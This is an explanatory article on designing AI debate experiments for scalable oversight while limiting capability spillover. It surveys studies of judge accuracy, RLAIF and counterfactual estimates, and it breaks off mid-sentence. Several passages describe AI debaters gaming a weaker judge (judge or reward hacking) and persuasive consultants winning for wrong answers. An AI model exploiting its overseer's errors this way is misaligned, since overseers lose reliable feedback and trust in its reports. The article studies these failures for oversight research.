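# Designing debate experiments to limit capability gains

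## What debate experiments are and how they can advance capabilities

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict is used as the reward to train both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers have since tested debate with human debaters, with existing language models and, more recently, with models they train to debate.

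Debate experiments can advance capabilities as a side effect. A system that learns to win arguments about mathematics may also get better at mathematics, and anyone can use a published method for training it, including developers with no interest in oversight. The size of this effect depends a good deal on the experiment's design, since some debate experiments train capable models and others involve no training.

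### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues began by ordering tasks by difficulty. For the easiest, such as classifying an image, a person can demonstrate the task for a machine to imitate. For harder tasks, such as a robot learning a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. For harder tasks still, the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The two systems keep responding to each other until they reach a point the person can judge.

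In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. Neither is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents train by self-play, in which copies of one model play each other and each improvement on one side forces the other to improve.

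The judge has to follow only the line of argument the agents pick out. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. Alice, one of the agents, gives a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half, which commits her to a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that one number is prime.

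Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose a judge H works in polynomial time, so its effort grows no faster than a power of the length of the question q. A judge who answers alone computes H(q), which covers the class of problems called P. If an agent supplies evidence x for the judge to check, the formula becomes ∃x H(q, x), and the class is NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means Alice wins only if some x survives every possible y. With polynomially many rounds, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Real debaters do not play optimally, and Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. In practice, the method depends on the empirical claim that lying in a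 debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Under the proposal, a trained debater can state its answer without debating, so it is also an ordinary question-answering system. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be roughly as strong as AI trained without safety measures, because developers are less likely to adopt a method that weakens their models. They worried that debate might reduce performance, but were hopeful partly because they thought constructing counterarguments is a good way to think. If so, debate training could produce better reasoners.

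### One debate from proposal to verdict

Many later experiments give the two agents different jobs. The proposer (Alice, or the generator, in some papers) gives an answer and defends it. The critic (often Bob) attacks it. An example that Irving and colleagues use, about where to go on vacation, fits this form:

- **Proposal.** The proposer recommends Alaska.
- **Critique.** The critic objects that Bali would be better. Bali sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree.
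- **Rebuttal.** The proposer points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
- **Verdict.** The judge, who had forgotten about the passport, rules for Alaska.

With one more turn, the critic could have replied that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which would have made Bali a viable option again. A judge can feel sure at any point in a debate and still be wrong, so the number of turns matters when designing the experiment.

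*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the same game with mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it within a word limit, and in the longer version the proposer rebuts. A weaker model then judges whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample the judge eight times and average the votes, so if six of the eight favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A single model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge is not trained.

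Success in a debate experiment can mean judge accuracy (how often the judge's verdict matches the truth) or proposer accuracy (how often the proposer's own answer is correct), and the two are easy to confuse. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the field had shown improvements in the supervisor's accuracy, although its goal was to train more accurate models. The distinction matters for limiting capability gains because a more accurate proposer is a more capable model on that task.

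To learn whether the critic helps, researchers compare debate with a condition that has no critic. This is usually consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces it to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. In several consultancy experiments, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which puts consultancy at a disadvantage against debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this requirement, so their consultancy differs from debate mainly in lacking a critic. Comparisons between studies need to account for which version each one used.

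### Training debaters, running finished models, and multi-agent debate

The 2018 proposal describes debate as a way to train models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a training method. It describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained language model through a debate game that rewards honesty, then continues training it while it is used to automate AI research inside an AI company.

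Using an AI judge's verdict as the reward is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The simplest version has no opponent. A model answers, a judge model scores the answer, and training reinforces high-scoring answers. The main alternative is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program compares the model's answer with a known correct one. RLVR therefore suits mathematics better than, say, research strategy. RLAIF doesn't need known answers, but it can lead to judge hacking, where the model gets high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. In principle a critic should expose such exploits, but the critic can also learn to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists judge exploitation as an open problem for debate training.

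Much debate research uses inference-only experiments, which prompt or sample from existing models without changing their weights. These experiments can show whether a judge does better after reading a debate, but only for debaters as they are now. Some researchers extend them with best-of-N, where they sample N outputs and keep the one that a scorer, such as the judge, rates highest. They treat this selection as a low-compute approximation of what training would have reinforced.

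Multi-agent debate is a different technique with a similar name. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which several instances of a language model each write a candidate answer and then work towards a consensus. Its sole purpose is to improve scores on reasoning and factual questions, so those gains are intended rather than a side effect of safety research. There is usually no judge, and nobody is trying to supervise a system stronger than themselves. However, the two literatures cite each other, and researchers in both now train models on the exchanges.

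### What counts as a capability externality

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduces the standard term for this side effect. A capabilities externality, or spillover for short, is an increase in general AI capabilities caused by research meant to improve safety. The paper gives the example of a researcher who starts from model A and wants to improve a safety metric. The researcher might build model B, which does better on that metric and no better at anything else, or model C, which improves on both the metric and general capabilities. The increase in general capabilities from model A to model C is a capabilities externality.

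They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision-making in typical environments. They argue that extra intelligence can help or harm safety, so a researcher who delivers model C has not clearly reduced the total risk, even though the safety metric went up. They do not call increases in general capabilities bad in themselves.

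One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples, truthfulness, is closely related to debate. Truthfulness sounds like a safety goal, but a model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. It can also become better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or more honest, meaning that it reports what it believes. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead of accuracy. This advice is hard to apply to debate, because proposer accuracy on questions with known answers is a convenient test of whether debate training works. By this definition, any improvement on that test is also a capability gain, at least on that task. Whether the gain matters outside the experiment depends on how general it is and on whether developers could already get it by other means.

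### Three routes from a debate study to more capable AI

Debate experiments can advance capabilities most directly by improving **the trained model**. *Debate*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists the possibility that self-play could draw out further capabilities among the method's attractions. The chapter compares this with AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing itself, but notes that the idea had not yet been tested empirically. Kenton and colleagues train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and its accuracy rises during training. The trained model is better at solving competition problems, whether or not it debates again. They also point to SPIRAL, whose developers use zero-sum games between language models to teach reasoning. SPIRAL takes its rewards from the rules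 of games instead of from a judge, so it is only indirect evidence about debate, but it supports the general idea that models can improve by competing with each other.

A study can also spread capability through **the published training method**, even if the trained weights are deleted. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a section on debate and self-play among its general techniques. It reports that they improve factual accuracy and create a curriculum that gets harder as the agents improve. According to the survey, developers currently use self-play mainly to generate synthetic data for strengthening weaker models, and much less as a live alignment protocol. Self-play also has roots well outside safety research, so debate papers are not solely responsible for this use, but it shows how easily developers can adopt a technique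 for a different purpose.

How much a developer gains from debate depends on the task. Kenton and colleagues remark that where correct answers exist, one would simply train on them, so on mathematics with an answer key, a debate recipe offers a capabilities team little that RLVR does not. Debate is meant for tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research, where any developer would value a reward that resists hacking. A mathematics experiment may therefore understate the capabilities spillover from a method that later proves to work on such tasks.

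Finally, debate experiments can advance capabilities because **benchmark gains attract attention**. Du and colleagues reported that multi-agent debate beat single-model baselines on six tasks. Others then moved from prompting models to training them. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) applied the idea to four small models, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained models to perform better both with other models and alone. They did so even though a 2024 study, cited by Kenton and colleagues, had found multi-agent debate no better for reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Nobody can say how much of the later work the original scores inspired.

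Estimates of how much attention a safety technique attracts can differ widely, as they did in a dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments of their outputs. In the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as an extra investment on the order of $10 billion, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another thought that ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Even if both agreed that ChatGPT drew enormous attention, they could disagree about whether RLHF was responsible.

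### The decisions a researcher faces

A researcher who wants to limit spillover has five decisions to make. The order matters because early choices settle later ones. For instance, a team that trains no debaters has no new weights to release.

1. **Estimate.** How much could the study add to general capabilities, by each of the three routes, compared with what developers can already do?
2. **Train or not.** Does the research question concern how debaters change under training, or would an inference-only experiment answer it?
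3. **Task and model.** How weak or artificial can the task and the models be before the findings stop applying to the systems that debate is meant to oversee? A task can also be too easy. At saturation, models already score so high that no improvement can be seen.
4. **Measures.** Which results would show that oversight improved, and which would show that the debaters merely became more capable?
5. **Release.** Who gets the weights, the code, the data and the details of the training method?

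## Estimating a study's capability gain before it starts

Researchers can roughly estimate capability spillover before a study starts, because the research plan already specifies whether any weights will change, what the debaters will work on and how strong they are. Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-risk sheet is a starting point. Researchers answer its 15 questions to judge how their own work affects existential risks from AI, meaning risks of permanent harm to humanity's future.

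Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities:

- Question 9: How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? The simplest good answer is that it improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externalities.
- Question 10: How might the work hasten general capabilities or existential risks? The aim is to make researchers argue against themselves.
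- Question 11: Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- Question 12: Does it help research towards any of a long list of general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or doing research?
- Question 13: Among people, does the ability in question closely track general cognitive ability or education? If so, it may be part of general intelligence in machines too.
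- Question 14: Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or by means of them?

Questions 9 and 10 need written answers and the rest are boxes to tick. A tick counts against the study, but Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer is decisive. Question 15 has space for doubts and clarifications.

### How researchers have answered

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled in the sheet for a study of RLHF, which usually treats all feedback as if it came from one person. They simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise and found that a standard algorithm learned much better when it sent each question to the teacher who knew most about it. On a task where a simulated figure learns to walk, the average reward rose from 259 to 890.

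Reward modelling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict people's judgments, had already improved language models. In their answer to question 10, they wrote that improving it further could bring more capability gains and hasten existential risk. It could also reduce the expertise needed to train models, which would let more people misuse them. Their own experiments used small simulated environments and did not advance any applied task, but they thought the value of the work depended mostly on whether reward modelling in general was good for safety. They expected that it was, but said they were unsure.

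Hendrycks and Mazeika draw the boundary more tightly in their example sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training. The method makes image classifiers harder to fool but lowers their ordinary accuracy, so it seems to improve safety without advancing capabilities. Other researchers later used it to improve language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this but leave the boxes for questions 11 and 12 empty, because the later work was not part of the paper. A debate researcher also has to decide whether to count later work, since a small debate experiment may add almost nothing to capabilities by itself and still contribute to a line of research that adds a lot.

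Some researchers argue that their method can't add much capability because it leaves the model unchanged. One paper on reading and steering a model's internal representations answers question 9 by saying that the technique nudges the behaviour of a fixed model, so it doesn't broadly improve capabilities. The same argument would apply to any inference-only debate experiment. It is a good reason to expect no gain from a trained model, since the experiment doesn't train one, but a weaker reason to expect no gain from the published method. A prompting technique can get better answers out of a model without changing its weights, and multi-agent debate is designed to do this.

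Conceptual work gets the lowest estimates. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) states in its answer to question 10 that it hastens capabilities only as much as any comprehensive model of society might.

In most of these cases, researchers assess their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples include two papers they wrote together. There is also no scale, so two people can tick the same boxes and disagree about how much the ticks matter.

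### Whether someone else would have done it anyway

A study can produce a capability gain without making much difference to how capable AI becomes. Researchers therefore apply a counterfactual test, counting a gain only if others would not soon have produced it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a version of this test in their sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for checking whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library to sample text from GPT-2 more efficiently. They admitted that this contributed to capabilities research, but left the box for question 12 empty because other tools already gave similar speedups.

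That case was easy because the substitutes already existed. Usually researchers have to predict them. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argues that others were increasingly certain to develop it as it became more useful. He also argues that safety research in general should have little spillover because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up AI, and adding people to a problem has diminishing returns. His "wild" guess is that his own work between 2017 and 2020 accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

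A commenter replied that RLHF was not inevitable. By the commenter's count, a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and in that time no capabilities-focused lab set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The commenter also recalled that researchers had defended their RLHF work by saying it might not happen without them. That defense is hard to reconcile with the claim that RLHF was inevitable. If others would have done the work anyway, they would also have delivered its safety benefits, unless there is reason to think they would have left those out.

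*What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, makes the broader objection that events could always have gone many ways, so people with a stake in the answer can choose the version that suits them. The "someone else" who might have launched ChatGPT first was also mostly other researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and justified their work the same way. If each group excuses its work by pointing to the other, both could have held back.

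The test is still worth using, but "someone would have done it" is too vague. A researcher should be able to name groups working towards the same result and say roughly when they would get there. Groups that justify their own work by saying somebody else will do it shouldn't count. Timing matters because a study that brings a technique forward by two years has an effect even if the technique was certain to arrive eventually.

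### Debate research that aims at benchmark scores

For debate on mathematics, the groups include SPIRAL's developers and a team at the University of Maryland. The Maryland team introduced Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL) in *Learning from Self-Debate* in January 2026.

In SDRL, a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In the more successful version, the researchers then show the model one solution with the most common final answer and one with the second most common, and have it write new solutions. Training rewards any solution, original or new, whose final answer matches the answer key. There is no judge or opponent, so this is a form of RLVR with some debate added.

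The largest model in the study was Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. Five copies that debated for one round averaged 53.6% on four mathematics benchmarks after ordinary RLVR and 61.6% after SDRL. A single copy working alone went from 52.7% to 56.3%, which is the better measure of spillover because it shows what the model can do without debate. SDRL also has the model write extra solutions during training, so some of the improvement may come from the additional computation.

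Prompting untrained models to debate has been much less useful. Most later results agree with the 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found no advantage over majority voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tests 23 small models, comparing three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers, which uses the same budget. Debate had no advantage over the vote on any of the four tasks, although it did correct mistakes. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

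In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with having each model correct itself alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Its accuracy was equal or lower, partly because agents copied the majority or dropped correct reasoning after reading a peer's. They tested only teams of identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles, so their result doesn't rule out gains from assigning roles such as proposer and critic.

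Some evidence points the other way. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beats voting slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a more elaborate system scores 54.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 52.5% when a simple majority vote replaces its final stage. That comparison tests only one component and does not compare debate with voting at equal compute.

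The Maryland team explains why debate alone adds so little with a model it adapted from work by Choi and colleagues (2025). Let p be the probability that an agent gives the right answer. Suppose agents only move towards what their peers say, and the peers are right as often as the agent is. Then the expected value of p stays the same from round to round, and any improvement comes from the vote at the end. Now suppose agents also criticise what they read, and their criticism favours the right answer more than their existing beliefs did, by an amount δ. The expected value after one round becomes:

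p + δ / (S + C)

Here S is the weight of evidence the agent has already built up and C is the weight added in a round. S keeps growing, so each round helps less than the last. Agents that have read the same arguments also start to make the same mistakes, which makes their vote less informative. If N agents give answers with correlation ρ, their vote is worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, or about 1.7 for five agents with a correlation of 0.5.

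Separating prompting from training helps estimate a study's capability gain. Prompted debates don't change δ. SDRL is meant to raise it, and training a critic to find flaws for a judge might raise it too. If critic training does raise δ, the model would also get better at checking its own work.

### Comparing the gain with existing models

A researcher can begin the counterfactual test for the trained model by checking whether a better model is already available. After SDRL, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.2% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 24.7% after ordinary RLVR. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues used as a judge, solved 66.7% of a private set of similar problems with no extra training. This comparison is rough because the problems differ. But Flash Lite was the weak model in that experiment, and the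 strongest models of late 2026 are much better, so nobody who wants a capable mathematics model needs the SDRL weights.

A similar gain on a model near the frontier would be a different matter, since it could produce abilities that no available system has.

The comparison is less reassuring about the method, because a developer can try a method that works on a small model on a large one. With SDRL, a model working alone gained 1.5 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 1.3 at 4 billion and 3.6 at 8 billion. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that the gain shrinks with size.

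### Why tasks without an answer key carry the most risk

In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues' debate-trained model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, while a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. RLVR isn't available for summarising very long documents, open-ended research or questions that depend on value judgments, so developers have to rely on a human or AI judge. Kenton and colleagues think RLAIF could become a dominant training method for these tasks, partly because developers can use a general-purpose judge instead of designing a separate reward for each task.

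Judge hacking limits how long developers can usefully train a model against a judge. In mathematics, they can see when accuracy starts to fall and return to an earlier version of the model, but in open-ended research they can't easily measure accuracy, so they don't know when to stop. A judge that stays reliable through a long training run is therefore especially valuable for open-ended research.

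Oversight researchers need to study the same tasks, because these are the ones where people struggle to check the answers. Christiano includes them in a short list of work he is particularly excited about. Daniels-Koch and Freedman count some of the capability gain as a safety benefit, because AI may improve quickly at things that are easy to measure, such as making a profit, and lag on things that are hard to measure, such as alignment research. Better feedback could narrow that gap. They acknowledge that Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree, and safety researchers still argue about whether to avoid externalities at all. The improvement still counts as a capability gain in an estimate, since a model that is good at alignment research will probably be good at other research too.

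The counterfactual test is also less reassuring here. Kenton and colleagues believe they were the first to show that debate training reduces reward hacking with highly capable models on tasks that still have room for improvement. The closest parallel work they cite, by Wells and colleagues (2026), also trains debaters against a weaker judge. So the most obvious candidate to do this work in their place may be another oversight team, as in the history that *What just happened?* recounts. But any company that trains models with AI judges will run into judge hacking and has good commercial reasons to fix it. Someone would probably solve the problem, but it is hard to say how soon or whether they would use debate.

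### Filling in the sheet for two studies

In a hypothetical reading study, existing models debate questions about a story the judge hasn't read, and the researchers record how often the judge picks the right answer. In a hypothetical research study, a team trains a near-frontier model through debate to write research proposals, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. The researchers in each study might answer as follows.

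| Question | Reading study | Research study |
|---|---|---|
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It tests whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. The debaters don't change. | It tests whether a critic prevents judge hacking where there is no answer key. The model may also become a better researcher. |
| 10. How might it hasten capabilities? | Someone could reuse the prompts to get better answers from existing models, though voting would probably do as well. | Developers would gain a usable reward for work they currently struggle to score. |
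| 11. Usual capabilities tasks? | No. Reading comprehension is a common benchmark, but the study doesn't try to improve models at it. | Yes. AI developers want systems that can do research. |
| 12. General goals? | No. | Yes, including reasoning, planning and doing research. |
| 13. Tracks general ability in people? | Yes. | Yes. |
| 14. Safety by way of capabilities? | No. | Yes. Oversight improves because the critic gets better at finding flaws. |
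| 15. Other uncertainties | The result may not hold for trained debaters. | Would another group publish a similar method soon? |

Question 13 doesn't distinguish between the two studies, and it probably won't distinguish between many debate studies, because people's performance on most tasks hard enough to debate will correlate with their education. Questions 12 and 14 are more useful.

The expected spillover from the reading study is close to zero. The study produces no weights, prompts for debate are already public, and capabilities teams don't compete on judge accuracy. The estimate would rise if the researchers happened to find a prompt that made the debaters themselves much better readers.

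A debate study could add to capabilities through its model weights, its method and the attention it attracts. Keeping the weights private would address only the first of these. Using a small model would make the weights less valuable, but others could still try the method on a larger one. Before starting, the team should write down which groups it expects to publish something similar, and when. If it can't name any, it should attribute the whole gain to its own study.

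A smaller model would also make the result less convincing. Question 5 on the sheet is partly about whether researchers have demonstrated their findings on leading-edge tasks or models, because Hendrycks and Mazeika think fragile results are less likely to shape how AI develops. A capabilities team would learn less from a small model, but so would the people who need to know whether debate can oversee a large one.

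## Running debates without training the debaters

Not training the debaters avoids the most direct way a debate experiment could increase capabilities, but it also means the debaters never adapt to the judge. Some questions about debate don't depend on that adaptation, and researchers can partly answer those that do.

### Three kinds of inference-only experiment

In a prompted debate, researchers assign roles to existing models, run debates on questions with known answers, and compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. They can also check whether the judge scores correct proposals higher than wrong ones. Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, so this check shows which way training would push the debaters at first. It can't show what happens once the debaters have adapted to the reward and the judge is reading arguments the untrained models would never have made.

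Repeated sampling, usually with best-of-N, imitates some of that adaptation. A larger N approximates stronger training pressure. If the judge's scores rise with N while accuracy falls, the researchers have found judge hacking without training anything.

However, sampling can only select from what the model already does. If a debater uses some trick in one debate out of 1,000, the chance that 50 samples include it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the trick came up once during reinforcement learning, training could make it slightly more common and build on it over many updates.

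In-context or prompt optimisation changes what the debater reads rather than its weights. A model might see transcripts and verdicts from its earlier debates and try to do better, or researchers might rewrite its prompt until it wins more often. This can produce arguments that the original prompt almost never would, so it can help show how a debater could exploit the judge if it tried. But learning from past debates in context differs from learning through weight changes, so the model may not find the same strategies that training would. If it finds none, that is weak evidence that training would be safe.

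### The 2024 experiments

Later work builds on methods established by two studies from 2024. In one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for three rounds about a short story that the judge could not read. AI judges chose the correct answer from two options 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question. When a single consultant argued for an assigned answer, AI judges reached 54% and human judges 78%.

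The researchers also wanted to know what would happen as debaters became more persuasive. Instead of training the debaters, they used best-of-N and, for some models, a second technique in which the debater revises its argument in response to the most helpful of several critiques. Like the judge, the model that picked the winning arguments couldn't see the story, so it stood in for the judge. The researchers also tuned the debaters' prompts and settings to win more often, which is a mild form of prompt optimisation.

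In a tournament between 20 debaters built this way, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones, because selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that existing models have already learned to argue well for the truth and badly against it, so optimisation has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. The result is encouraging for debate, but the tournament imitates training imperfectly, because the 20 debaters came from four language models and the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than the optimisation did.

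*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) widened the range to nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, using about 5 million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But when a weaker judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

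Best-of-N also had less effect here. The debaters wrote four versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive, but judge accuracy was about the same as when they wrote only one. The team called this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference either.

The two studies may disagree partly because they selected arguments differently. Khan and colleagues sampled up to 16 arguments and chose between them with a model that had the same limited information as the judge. In the nine-task study, the debater model picked its own best argument out of four. Training would reward whatever the actual judge prefers, so best-of-N approximates training only as well as the selecting model matches that judge's preferences. A team that wants to learn about training from best-of-N should therefore select arguments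 with the judge it plans to train against.

In the nine-task study, the researchers looked separately at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong, judges accepted it much more often from a consultant than from a debater. When it was right, they were slightly less accurate with debate than with consultancy. If developers used these verdicts as rewards, consultancy would be more likely than debate to reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

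Neither the design nor the results of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study concerned spillover. They thought it sensible to check how debate performs at inference before using it for training, and they listed training the debaters as the most immediate next step. They also wrote that their interest was in the behaviour training would produce, about which prompting gives little evidence.

### When a critic helps the judge

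Results with newer models are more varied. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the problem and the proposer's answer throughout. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and the judge then decided whether it was correct.

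Researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges' verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
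| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

On the three pairs that gained, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

The researchers explain the split with a condition they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both parts held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the two that didn't. The gpt-oss judge, for example, became less careful when a critic joined. It worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers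 reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those with a critic.

Debate doesn't necessarily help a judge just because the debaters are better at checking answers than at finding them. All five debaters were better at checking, but two of them had judges who gained nothing from debate.

Researchers can test this condition with little compute before they train anything, by having the critic and the judge each mark a set of answers with known solutions. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, training that pair would probably do little for oversight, and skipping it avoids any capability gains the training would have produced. The test might occasionally rule out a pair whose critic would have become good with training.

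Five pairs are too few to establish the condition, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis that fits their data. Both puzzle pairs gained and only one of the three programming pairs did, so the type of task could also partly explain the results. The debater and judge always came from the same developer, and such models may miss the same errors. The critic could also agree with the proposer, and both could win or lose together. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the critic gains only when the proposer loses, so its objections might be less reliable.

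A single critique produced the whole gain. On the pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time without the rebuttals. A team studying verdicts at inference can therefore save compute by running shorter debates. The researchers warn against applying this to training, where extra rounds might still affect what the debaters learn.

### Human judges and AI judges

Leaving out training also makes it easier to study human judges, who can't read millions of transcripts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with human judges, covering 507 decisions, and more than 40 with AI judges. The debaters were always copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They argued over pairs of statements, one true and one false, on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about,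 such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

The researchers recorded each judge's beliefs before the debate and arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate. Among those who heard from a single consultant, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

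The rise of 16 points probably overstates how much people learned. With two statements to choose from, guessing gives 50%, so a group that starts at 41.3% would gain almost 9 points by guessing at random. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it could not have gained much this way. Combining several people's votes improved accuracy, which reached 65.3% after the debate when the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence.

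Debate's effect on the accuracy of AI judges varied by model. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models started with much higher accuracy than the human judges, which left less room for debate to help.

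The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold correct or mistaken beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, so the study's title is a little too broad. It is also unclear whether a model told to believe something false behaves like a person who really believes it.

An AI judge can't simply replace a human one. An experiment on whether debate helps people needs human judges, but it doesn't require further training of the debaters. The same is true of experiments on how many judges to use or how to combine their votes.

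### Imitating training with a tree of samples

None of these experiments lets the proposer and the critic improve against each other, as they would in training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first work on debate in 2026, imitated this with a nested form of best-of-N. The group wanted a cheap way to compare debate formats on frontier models before committing to reinforcement learning. For each question, the procedure works as follows:

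1. The debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes 50 solutions.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution, making 2,500.
3. It writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, making 50,000.
4. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each full exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes" as a share of its total for "yes" and "no".
5. The researchers work backwards from the scores. They favour rebuttals with high scores, which gives each critique a value. They then favour critiques with low values, since the critic wants the proposer to lose, and this gives each solution a value. Finally, they favour solutions with high values.
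6. They calculate the proposer accuracy of the solutions selected in this way.

"Favour" has an exact meaning here. Imagine drawing n items at random from a pool of N, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeping the one with the highest score. If the items are ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, the item with rank r is the one kept with probability:

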